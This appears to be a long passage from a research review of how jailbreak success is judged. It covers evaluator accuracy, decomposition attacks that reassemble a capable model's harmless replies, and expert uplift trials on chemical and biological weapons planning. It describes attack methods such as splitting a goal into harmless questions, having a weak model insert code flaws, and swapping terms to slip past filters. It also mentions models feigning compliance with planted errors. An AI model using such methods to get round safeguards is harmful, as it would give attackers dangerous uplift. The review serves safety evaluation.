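*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that removes irrelevant text from a response before giving a verdict. The judge splits the response into segments, extracts those that bear on the original request, and repeats the extraction as long as the result becomes more relevant and concise. On 330 labelled responses, its accuracy was 97.3 percent with repeated extraction, 90.9 percent with a single round and 87.9 percent with none.

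However, Huang and colleagues labelled each of these 330 responses successful if the model understood the request and gave a complete, clear and on-topic answer, even if the answer was false. The wrong robot reply meets that standard. They also report that JailMeter correctly passed all 100 of GPT-4's replies to harmless requests, but a judge that passed everything would have done equally well.

### Different results on the same responses

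The 330 responses are still useful for comparing judges because two research groups have used them. All come from GPT-4o mini, none contains a stock refusal, and 73 (22 percent) are successes by Huang and colleagues' standard. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later tested six judges on them, using the same recent open-weight model that does not refuse requests for every judge that needs a language model. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two papers.

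| Judge | Tested by | Successes found | Failures wrongly passed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar, three criteria | Huang and colleagues | 72 of 73 | 233 of 257 | 92% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | Huang and colleagues | 62 of 73 | 54 of 257 | 35% |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | Huang and colleagues | 18 of 70 | 8 of 244 | 8% |
| Phrase matching and Llama Guard | Huang and colleagues | 0 of 73 | 0 of 257 | 0% |
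| JailMeter | Huang and colleagues | 69 of 73 | 5 of 257 | 22% |
| JailbreakBench, single verdict | Mu | 55 of 73 | 30 of 257 | 26% |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | Mu | 65 of 73 | 15 of 257 | 24% |
| JADES | Mu | 67 of 73 | 10 of 257 | 23% |

The reported success rate for one set of responses ranges from 0 to 92 percent, depending on the judging method. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge when successes are rare. The combination of phrase matching and Llama Guard marked every response as a failure and was still 78 percent accurate, because 78 percent of the responses were failures.

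JailbreakBench's judge missed 18 successes and wrongly passed 30 failures. These errors nearly cancelled out, so it reported a success rate of 26 percent, close to the true 22 percent. They might not cancel out for another attack. This is a reason for some caution about FJAR too, because Liu and colleagues compared its success rates with the students' rates, which can be similar even when FJAR and the students disagree about individual responses.

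The StrongREJECT rubric identified a quarter of the successes in one test and nearly nine tenths in the other. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to apply the rubric, and Mu used the newer model, so the choice of model may matter as much as the rubric. GPT-4o mini also seems to have given no usable score for 16 of the 330 responses, since the published percentages fit a total of 314.

Mu concludes that JADES was the best of the six judges, ahead of StrongREJECT. JADES scored 95.2 percent accuracy on the set that JailMeter's developers built, so JailMeter must have scored lower than that, though its developers had reported 97.3 percent. JADES also fell short of its own developers' figure, scoring 92.3 percent on the 400 responses where they had reported 98.5. This second comparison is less certain because Mu's percentages imply about 210 successes among the 400 responses, while Chu and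 colleagues labelled 255 as at least partly successful.

The comparison is valuable because it comes from outside the groups that built these judges, but only one researcher did it and it needs repeating. A test published the same month reached nearly the opposite result. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) ran JADES on Gemini 3 Flash, using 262 of the 400 responses and leaving out the partial successes. JADES was right 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.0 percent for a single verdict and 92.0 percent for StrongREJECT.

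### Harmful answers that judges miss

Judges can also miss real successes. OpenAI's moderation classifier found almost none of the successes that Liu and colleagues' students identified. A correct and dangerous answer can be written in the neutral tone of a textbook, without the language that such a classifier flags. This is a particular concern with joined answers, because the target model wrote the parts in reply to harmless-looking questions.

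Judges also miss harmful answers that come with disclaimers, which a reader can simply ignore. Chu and colleagues found that JailbreakBench's and HarmBench's judges often marked a response as unsuccessful when long legal and ethical warnings surrounded a short piece of usable information. Phrase matching makes the same mistake whenever a useful answer includes an apology or warning on its list.

The judge may also refuse to process harmful material. When Chu and colleagues ran most of JADES on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, agreement between the two versions was only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 had often refused. This is why Mu and several other researchers use judges that rarely or never refuse.

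Missed successes matter most when the true success rate is high. If 80 percent of responses succeed and a judge detects only a quarter of them, the measured rate will be about 20 percent, and a developer could mistake a serious weakness for a minor one. Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse some requests regardless of the quality of its answer. For those requests, a judge that requires correct answers will understate how often the model broke its rules, even if it measures usefulness well.

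### Facts the judge does not know

A judge can catch some errors by reasoning alone. For example, it can work out without special knowledge of robots that steering right when the left sensor detects the line makes the drift worse. But nothing in the text reveals a false melting point, so the judge has to recall the true value or look it up.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 154 responses in which a model feigned compliance and deliberately included errors. Every judge ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the share of these responses passed by each judge, including SEAV, which Wu and colleagues developed.

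| Judge | Responses passed |
|---|---|
| Single verdict | 57.8% |
| Single verdict with web search | 57.1% |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | 95.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

Nobody checked that each deceptive response was wrong, and some may contain correct information by accident, so a judge that passed one did not necessarily make a mistake. Still, the judges did much worse on these responses than they did against human labels. StrongREJECT, the most accurate judge on the 262 human-labelled responses, passed nearly all the deceptive ones.

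Part of the reason is probably that these responses were unusually detailed. In a follow-up check, another language model judged that 85.7 percent of them had enough specifics, such as quantities and named materials, compared with 44.6 percent of the 262 human-labelled responses. A rubric that rewards specific and convincing answers will also give high scores to carefully fabricated ones.

SEAV splits a response into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one and checks whether they are in a workable order. It still passed about 40 percent of the deceptive responses with Gemini 3 Flash and 18.2 percent with GLM-5. The lower rate could mean that GLM-5 is just stricter, but SEAV still did fairly well on the human-labelled responses with GLM-5, so strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

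Model judges can also miss steps that are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues took 137 how-to procedures from WikiHow and rearranged the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT had passed 136 of the originals, and it changed its verdict on only 1.5 percent of those after the rearrangement. JADES changed 15.8 percent of its passes. The single-verdict judge changed 71.9 percent, but it also changed 26.6 percent when the new order was workable, so some of its changes reflected instability rather than detection of the error. SEAV's figures were 61.0 and 9.6 percent. A joined answer is particularly likely to have its steps in the wrong order, because the composer has to arrange them.

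Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to multi-step responses that four public collections had labelled successful. It rejected 51 percent of them in one collection, 35 percent in another, 22 percent in a third and none in the fourth. No independent reader settled which label was right when SEAV and a collection disagreed. SEAV may have missed further errors, given how many deceptive responses it passed, but it may also have rejected correct steps because it found no source to support them.

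Looking facts up helps when a good source exists. Chu and colleagues wrote 50 harmful questions that Wikipedia answers, and adding a fact-checking step to JADES raised its accuracy on 200 responses by more than 10 percentage points, to 97 percent. The same kind of step did not help on the deceptive responses. Dangerous details are often missing from public sources or wrong in them, so a test based on Wikipedia probably overstates how well the method works.

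Without a source to check against, a judge relies on what it learned in training, and it may have learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging. When a request has no expert reference, Mei and colleagues' judge checks each step of the response against its own knowledge, so its verdict can be no more reliable than that knowledge.

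## Reassembled answers scored by model judges

Multiple-choice scores don't measure whether a composer can turn a target model's replies into a working program or a complete plan. Two studies had the composer write the finished product and used language models to score it. In both, more capable target models generally led to higher scores, but it is much less clear how many of the products would have worked.

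### Programs with a deliberate flaw

Jones and colleagues ran the earlier study in 2024, on models that are now long outdated. They had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class and list three security flaws to avoid in each, which gave 300 tasks. The target, one of three Claude 3 models, wrote an ordinary solution from instructions that did not mention the chosen flaw. A weak model whose instructions included the real goal then altered the program. An attack succeeded if the final program solved the problem and contained the flaw.

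The target model therefore received one harmless request instead of several, and the composer only had to edit one reply, which is probably easier than joining several.

As a baseline, Jones and colleagues also had each model do both steps alone, writing the ordinary program and then adding the flaw. The table gives the percentage of the 300 tasks that succeeded.

| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in both steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
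|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero alone because it refused every time. The main result is that Llama 2 70B scored 43 percent with Opus, compared with about 3 percent at most alone, the largest gain of any pair. Mistral 7B reached a higher rate with Opus but started from 24 percent. Mixtral gained only 6 points over its one-step score, which could be chance, and gained nothing when the target was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three.

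The baseline is also a rare measurement of reassembly loss on free-form work. Mistral and Mixtral almost never refused, yet doing the task in two steps lowered their scores by 7 and 9 points. Llama 2 13B's poor score shows little about its ability, because it refused 84 percent of the time even with Opus's program to work from.

### Could the judge have produced the gap?

GPT-4 read each program and judged whether it would run and solve the problem as written, and whether someone could exploit the flaw. Jones and colleagues name this reliance on GPT-4 as a main limitation, and the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 keeps both the result and the caveat. They still expect the finding to hold because the gaps between conditions are large, they did not tune the attack to score well with the judge, and GPT-4 was not one of the models under test. They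 also argue that a judge that reads code badly should misjudge every condition about equally.

If that last point is right, their case is stronger than they claim. Equal error rates in every condition shrink the gap between conditions, so the true gap would be at least as large as the measured one.

But the two-part test gives a reason to expect GPT-4's mistakes to raise one success rate more than the other. A program in which GPT-4 wrongly reports the flaw counts as a success only if it also appears to work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 6 percent of the programs the weak model writes itself appear to work, compared with 80 percent of those it edits, and that GPT-4 wrongly reports the flaw in half of all programs without it. The success rates would be 3 and 40 percent, close to the real results, even if no program contained the flaw.

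Errors on that scale are unlikely. Adding a flaw is usually much easier than writing the program, so many of the edited programs probably did contain one. A lower rate of false alarms could still explain part of the gap, and the judge's instructions may have encouraged false alarms by naming the flaw to look for. Asking GPT-4 to look for the flaw in Claude's unedited programs would give a good idea of how often they occur. A judge can also favour professional-looking code even when the attack has not been tuned to exploit that preference.

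Jones and colleagues say it would have been too expensive to have experts label all 12,000 programs, and that some of the authors struggled to assess the code without a language model's help. But labeling a random sample would have been enough to test the main result. With 100 programs from each condition, the margin of error on a rate near 40 percent is about 10 points, far less than the gap between conditions.

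In the 2024 paper, people scored only a separate experiment on explicit images. DALL-E 3, the target, made an ordinary picture, and the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited it. The researchers labelled the pictures in shuffled order without being told how each was made, although the quality may have revealed the method for some. Averaged over three sets of 100, the success rate was 1 percent for Stable Diffusion alone, 6 percent when it did both steps, and 33 percent when DALL-E 3 made the first picture. This supports the general claim that a capable model's harmless work can help a weak one. It is little evidence about how well GPT-4 reads code, since judging a picture takes no expertise.

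### When the weak model plans the attack

In those experiments, a person divided the task. Jones and colleagues also tested an automated version, in which the weak model proposed three related harmless tasks, the target solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as reference material for the real task.

On 130 hacking tasks, also written by Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral succeeded 14 times when asked directly, 11 times when it did every step itself, and 28 times with help from Opus. The increase from 14 to 28 is probably not chance, but 14 mistaken verdicts in Mixtral's favour could also produce it, so the size of the gap is much weaker evidence of a real improvement here. Mistral 7B went from 3 successes to 7, which could easily be chance.

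The scoring standard is also less clear. According to the paper, a script had to solve the task and run without changes. The judge's printed instructions call for a single verdict on correctness and do not mention whether the script runs. They do mention whether the code would be a useful start, which is a much lower standard.

The other automated test used messages meant to lower a reader's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 role-played the reader, based on the posting history of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, and predicted whether each message would work. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4 predicted would work.

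| Intended readers | Mistral 7B, directly | Mistral 7B, every step | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Two at once | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

For a single reader, 21 of the 24 points gained came from splitting the task, and the remaining 4 or so could be due to chance. Without the baseline in which Mistral did every step, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from Claude. When one message had to work on two readers, Claude Opus contributed about half of the gain. No real person read the messages, so these figures measure only GPT-4's estimate of how well they would work on a reader.

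### Six hundred harmful goals

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* describes a larger experiment on newer models, with 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas from exam cheating and fake news to cybersecurity and bioterrorism. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that does not refuse requests wrote five harmless-looking questions for each goal. Eight target models each answered each of the 3,000 questions separately, in one to three sentences. The same Qwen model then combined each target model's five replies to a goal's questions into a final answer.

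The experiment is well suited to comparing targets because only the target model changed. Four model judges compared the joined answers in pairs for practical usefulness, without being told which target each came from. A target won a goal if at least three judges preferred its answer.

In both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, answers built from a larger model's replies won more often. The researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of size, since models in a family can also differ in training data and safeguards. GPT-5.2 was also competitive. DeepSeek-Chat did worse than several smaller open-weight models, and the researchers link this to its frequent refusals.

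The next table shows how often the judges agreed, regardless of which model they preferred. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated agreement rate for judges that pick at random and never declare a tie.

| Pair of target models | At least three judges agreed | All four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | 87.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 79.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 32B | 95.5% | 75.2% |
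| Gemma3 1B and 12B | 80.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma3 12B and 27B | 72.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 20.5% |
| Judges choosing at random | 62.5% | 12.5% |

A majority among three judges is a fairly low bar, since random choices would produce one more than 60 percent of the time. The judges reached a majority more often than that for every pair of targets, and most often when the targets differed greatly in size. The published win rates leave out goals without a majority, so they overstate the share of all goals that a model won. For example, if one of the two larger Gemma models had won 60 percent of the goals that produced a majority, it would have won only 44 percent of all 600.

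The comparison between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 is the least reliable. The judges split three to one on 60 percent of the goals. If all four had the same tendencies and voted independently, such splits should occur, on average, on at most half of the goals, however strong their preferences. At least one judge therefore probably had systematically different preferences, and the ranking of these two models may depend on which models were on the panel. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers treat this as a warning about the panel's reliability.

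### What a preference leaves open

A judge would probably prefer the detailed but wrong reply about the line-following robot to the vague one. That preference may be reasonable, but a reader couldn't build a working robot from either reply.

A win rate also does not measure the size of the difference between targets. Suppose one target's replies lead to a working answer 1 percent of the time and another's 2 percent. The second could win 90 percent of the comparisons if its failures were more detailed. It could have the same win rate if the two success rates were 50 and 95 percent, a difference that would matter far more to an attacker. The judges rated the margin of each win from 0 to 3, but the main results count only which target won.

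Voting reduces the effect of one judge's bias but not of a bias that all four share. If all the judges score answers too highly for invented detail, adding more judges with the same bias will make the wrong scores look more reliable.

### Nearly perfect scores

The researchers also had four open-weight models separately score every reassembled answer using StrongREJECT's rubric, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The table shows the average scores, along with the rates of partial refusals and of hard refusals, which leave the composer nothing useful.

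| Target model | Hard refusals | Partial refusals | Average score, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.960 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

GPT-5.2 refused at least partly in about a fifth of its replies and still had the highest score. The researchers conclude that partial refusals can leave a composer with enough information to assemble an answer. That is plausible, but the scores are not good evidence for it, because between 69 and 90 percent of the ratings, depending on the judge, were a perfect 1.

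The scores probably overstate the quality of the answers. Qwen3-0.6B is a tiny model that answered each question in a few sentences at most. It is hard to believe that five such replies usually contain nearly everything needed for such varied goals. Some of the goals, such as cheating in an exam, require little expertise, which may explain part of the result. The rest must come from lenient judges or from material the composer added.

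### The composer's own contribution

The researchers instructed the composer to use only the replies, add no facts of its own, and indicate when the replies were insufficient. They do not report checking whether it followed these instructions, and the scores for DeepSeek-Chat suggest that it may not have.

DeepSeek-Chat gave 332 hard refusals. If they fell on as few goals as possible, the composer had no useful replies for 66 goals. Even if every other answer got a perfect score, the answers to those 66 must then have averaged at least 0.5 for the overall average to reach 0.945. A composer that admitted it had nothing to work with should have scored close to zero on those goals.

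If the refusals instead fell on 332 different goals, each of those goals lacked one of its five replies, and the joined answers must have averaged at least 0.90. Four replies may sometimes be enough. The composer may also have filled the gap with a guess or written around it so smoothly that the judges did not detect it. Or the model that classified the refusals may have labelled some useful replies as hard refusals.

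The most useful missing test would have the composer, Qwen2.5-14B, answer its own five questions. It is much larger than Qwen3-0.6B and presumably knows more, so it might do better with its own answers than with the smaller model's. If it scored 0.94 alone, the same score it got with replies from Qwen3-8B, the uplift from GPT-5.2 would be only 0.04. Jones and colleagues included this kind of test, which makes their study better evidence of uplift, despite its older models and single judge.

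Another useful check would be to give the composer replies to questions about unrelated goals. If the scores stayed high, they would mostly reflect the composer's knowledge or fluency. Wang and colleagues used a similar control for mathematics problems.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* also does not compare the attack with asking the target directly or asking all five questions in one conversation, so it cannot show how much the attack adds. No person checked either kind of score. The researchers acknowledge this and say experts would need to review the answers before the scores could support claims about real harmful capability.

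### Running the code

Running programs in isolation, as Mei and colleagues' judge does, is a better way to score them than getting another opinion. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, one test with ordinary inputs and another for the flaw would have replaced both of GPT-4's verdicts. The 300 tasks share 100 programming problems, so one set of ordinary tests could serve three tasks. Jones and colleagues also asked for problems that specify any files or databases the program needs, which would make the test environment easier to build.

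Tests can miss errors too, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. A program may work in the test environment and fail on a real system with different software. But these testing mistakes don't depend on how professional the code looks, so they are less likely to favour programs that began as a capable model's work.

Most of the 600 goals in the later experiment do not call for a program, so checking those answers takes a person who knows the subject.

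## What grading by experts shows

An electronics engineer who reads the hobbyist's joined answer about the line-following robot can check things that a general rater or a model judge may miss. She knows whether the motor draws the stated current, and she notices when the circuit lacks a part that nobody mentioned or when a test comes before the wiring it depends on. She can judge whether a beginner could build the robot, and she can tell a fault that slows it slightly from one that stops it moving, such as an undersized battery.

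Specialists do not appear to have graded reassembled answers to harmful questions in any published study. Brown and colleagues marked answers against a key, Jones and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-4, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* used language models as judges throughout. The evidence from experts is therefore indirect and concerns single answers from models, some of them jailbroken, and plans that people wrote with a model's help.

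### Grading a plan that has to work

Blind grading hides who or what produced a plan, so a grader's belief that models are clever or useless cannot affect the score. It works less well when the writing style reveals that a model wrote the plan. A rubric makes graders more consistent, but it can omit errors that its writer did not foresee.

Adding up a rubric's points can also hide a fatal error, as with JADES. A plan for the robot might earn 92 of 96 points and lose the other four for specifying a battery too weak to move the robot. Some studies therefore also count critical failures, meaning errors that would each make the whole procedure fail.

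Agreement between graders is hard to interpret. If two graders each pass one plan in ten at random, they will agree on about 82 percent of plans, mostly by failing the same ones, so agreement of 85 percent would be barely better than chance. Specialists can also disagree for good reasons, since a biologist and a security expert will look for different faults.

### How chemists compared with automated scores

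Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, compared automated scores with chemists' judgments. The chemists compared 120 pairs of answers to four chemical-weapons tasks and chose the answer in each pair that would be more useful to a novice trying to carry out the steps. The table shows how well three automated methods matched the chemists' choices. The correlation also accounts for how strongly the chemists preferred one answer.

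| Method | Same choice as the chemists | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 72% | 0.43 |
| Count technical keywords from a rubric | 75% | 0.32 |
| Model judge that compares the answers part by part | 88% | 0.54 |

The keyword rubric beat the rule of choosing the longer answer by only about four pairs in 120, and it did worse on the correlation.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also had a language model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, such as a wrong quantity or two steps in the wrong order. Scores on the keyword rubric fell for 10.5 percent of the mistakes. The part-by-part judge caught 50.9 percent overall and 72.6 percent of the most blatant ones. These figures are approximate, because another language model checked whether the judge had caught each mistake.

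The best automated judge usually chose the same answer as the chemists but missed about half of the planted mistakes. A judge can pick the better of two answers without finding every error in either, especially when the answers come from different models, as they did in 76 of the 120 pairs.

Another weakness of the keyword rubric was that its keywords came from model-written answers. When Kaunismaa and colleagues scored published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry in the same way, the correct procedures contained about 40 percent of the keywords, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82 percent. Answers therefore scored higher for resembling a model's answer than for being correct. The researchers point out that these were research-level questions, which models probably answer worse than the weapons questions, so the test likely exaggerates the problem.

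The chemists' work took about a week and cost $20,545.50, or roughly $171 a pair. At that price, one comparison for each of the 600 goals in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* would cost about $103,000, which is a lot for an academic group, but a sample of 100 would cost about $17,000.

### Jailbroken answers against an unrestricted model

Anthropic used a similar rubric to test Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it puts on questions and replies. A language model grades each answer, giving points for details that recur in an unrestricted model's answers. In the later work by Cunningham and colleagues, a jailbroken answer counts as a success if it gets at least half of the unrestricted model's score, so an answer can pass even if it lacks an essential detail.

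Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, checked some of the high-scoring answers by hand. Most attackers had got past the filter by replacing dangerous terms with milder or vaguer ones. The resulting answers contained many of the right keywords, but many did not give a reader enough context to act on them. This is probably the closest published evidence on a common fault of reassembled answers, since harmless-looking questions also leave out the context that reveals the goal. However, the reviewers were checking their own company's filters, so they had an interest in finding the answers harmless, and they published only two examples.

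Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) compares scores from a public challenge consisting of eight questions about chemical weapons. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed averaged 4.8 points and the unrestricted model's answers averaged 7.0, so the jailbroken answers contained about 70 percent as much of the expected detail.

The shortfall is weak evidence of what the jailbreaks could have achieved, because the pass mark averaged 4.4 and, as Anthropic acknowledges, participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored 4.8 and the unrestricted model's scored 4.4. Participants also received feedback from the rubric grader, and on one question nobody passed with fewer than 40 rounds of it. A real attacker would have no such feedback and might stop with a worse answer without knowing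 it.

### Novices with a jailbroken model

In a trial from the same report, Anthropic gave 24 people with a science or technical background but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans with a rubric.

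The group with the unrestricted model scored significantly higher than the other two. The jailbreak and internet-only groups' scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, even though Anthropic had given the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak substantially weakened the model, and warns against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same.

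With eight people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly one and a half times the usual spread between individuals, so the jailbreak may have given some help that the trial missed. Anthropic does not report how many specialists graded the plans, how often they agreed or whether they knew which group each plan came from. The trial is still the best evidence in this report that getting answers out of a guarded model is different from getting useful help. It tested only one jailbreak, on a 2025 model, and newer models may lose less when jailbroken.

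Other trials from that year also found that an unrestricted model helped. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In Anthropic's account of these trials, one group had only basic internet resources and the other also had Claude without safeguards. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, and released it under stricter safeguards.

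### Counting the errors that would be fatal

The most detailed results are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published task with a virus. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical-failure checks, each for an error that would guarantee failure. All the models in the table either could use their full knowledge without refusing or had people working with them directly, so getting the answers did not require a decomposition attack.

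| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

Six biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than those who also had Mythos Preview. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, puts the internet-only group's average at 11.6 critical failures, but I would treat that number with some caution because the summary's figure for Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's. The model evidently helped biologists avoid many critical failures, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two.

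An average of 4.3 failed checks out of 18 means that a typical protocol passed 76 percent of them. If the checks were independent, fewer than 1 percent of protocols would pass all 18. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, but on the same assumption, only about 15 percent of protocols would have no fatal errors even at an average of 1.8. But if most people failed the same few checks, a small gain in the model's knowledge could produce many sound protocols at once.

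The groups were small, and the older Opus 4.5 appears to have done better than Opus 4.6, perhaps because its users had four days to finish instead of three. Differences of about one critical failure are therefore weak evidence, but the gap between Mythos Preview and the internet is much more convincing.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and several outside experts graded each plan. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Even the best plan had technical gaps, and the graders found the results similar to those with earlier models. The trial had no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model helped.

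The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. This fault could be worse in a decomposition attack, where the model receives only separate questions and so can't point out problems with the idea behind them.

### What experts found when they used the model

Expert red-teaming is less formal. A specialist works with the model on a dangerous scenario and then rates the help it gave. More than a dozen specialists did this with Mythos Preview. They rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could provide). They rated the feasibility of the resulting plan on a separate scale from 0 to 3.

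The median uplift rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave a 4. Most experts worked with the model until they thought their plan had only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. Two specialists in chemical weapons defence reached similar conclusions about chemistry.

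These ratings are not blind, and each expert had to imagine how far they would have got without the model. Several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that this might be partly because people miss errors outside their own field. The model worded speculation as confidently as established steps, which makes errors harder to notice. It also tended to suggest complicated solutions over simple ones, and one expert said some of its suggestions would have guaranteed failure.

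Anthropic's conclusions have become less reassuring with newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the company still judged that the model fell below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Results for Mythos Preview therefore don't establish a limit on what later models can do.

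Recent evidence on OpenAI's models is more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 before their release, using some open-ended questions graded by rubric. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. SecureBio did not systematically test the safeguards against jailbreaks, so its results concern what the models know more than what an attacker could extract.

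### The first studies, in 2024

Early results showed much smaller effects. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested biology experts and students on tasks related to creating a biological threat. GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and OpenAI did not consider the result conclusive.

The research institute RAND also studied attack planning in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. According to AI CERTs, a secondary source, four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans of 15 teams. The judges used the Delphi method, in which experts compare their scores and reasons and revise them towards a consensus. This can correct careless mistakes, but a confident judge may also sway the others.

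AI CERTs reports that the final score was the geometric mean of a biology score and a practicality score, which is the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 8 and 2 would get 4, compared with 5 for an ordinary average. This makes it harder for a strong half of a plan to compensate for a weak one, although either half could still contain a fatal error that its score doesn't reflect.

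RAND found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Plans written with a model were slightly less viable than those written without one, and DailyAI reports that no team produced a workable plan. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers said a more sensitive study would need more models, more participants and less variation in testing. Neither study is a good guide to current models.

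### How independent the grading is

Nearly all the detailed evidence since 2025 comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. This is partly to the company's credit, since it was the only one of the seven developers examined by the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that had published a human uplift trial. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI system card, found OpenAI's documents much less detailed than Anthropic's.

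A company that wants to release a model has a reason to find that its safeguards work and that its model falls short of a dangerous threshold. Outside experts graded some of the plans, which helps, but Anthropic chose the tasks and decided what result would count as worrying. The rubrics are not public. That is reasonable, since a full list of fatal errors would help an attacker, but it means readers can't check whether each supposed error would be fatal.

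Outsiders have asked for more independent tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) encourages Anthropic to run more trials with people, develop new tests with third parties and carry out independent risk assessments. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the tests for the highest thresholds are now "largely vibe checks" because models keep getting top marks on formal tests.

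A written plan also doesn't supply the hands-on skill needed to carry it out. Anthropic says a large gap would remain even if a protocol got a perfect score, because the work is difficult for experts too. Graders can say that a plan has no visible fatal error, but not whether a particular person could make it work.

### Would a flawed plan fail?

These results can be read as reassuring. If a plan contains four errors that would each ruin it, anyone who follows it will fail, however detailed and confidently written it is. Even biologists with doctorates who used a strong model did not remove all the fatal errors.

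The other reading is that a flawed plan is a draft that a capable user can repair. Suppose a plan has four fatal errors, and the user has an independent 50 percent chance of finding and fixing each one. He would fix all four only 6 percent of the time. If his chance of fixing each error were 90 percent, he would fix all four 66 percent of the time. A modest difference in skill can therefore greatly change how useful a flawed plan is.

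In the trials, biologists working with Mythos Preview averaged about as many critical failures as the model did when run as an agent, which suggests that general training in biology was not enough to catch its mistakes. The comparison is weak because there were only five agent runs and the agent had extra tools. Specialists in the field, by contrast, consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, but they already knew most of what they needed, so the model mainly saved them time.

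This makes the reassuring reading more plausible for novices than for experts, who can use fragments that would mislead anyone else. An attacker with a reassembled answer has less help fixing its errors than the people in these trials had. He cannot ask the guarded model to check the whole plan, because that would reveal his goal. He can still ask about a step he distrusts, but this only helps if he suspects the right one. He can also show the plan to a weak model that does not refuse, but that model may lack the knowledge needed to find the error.

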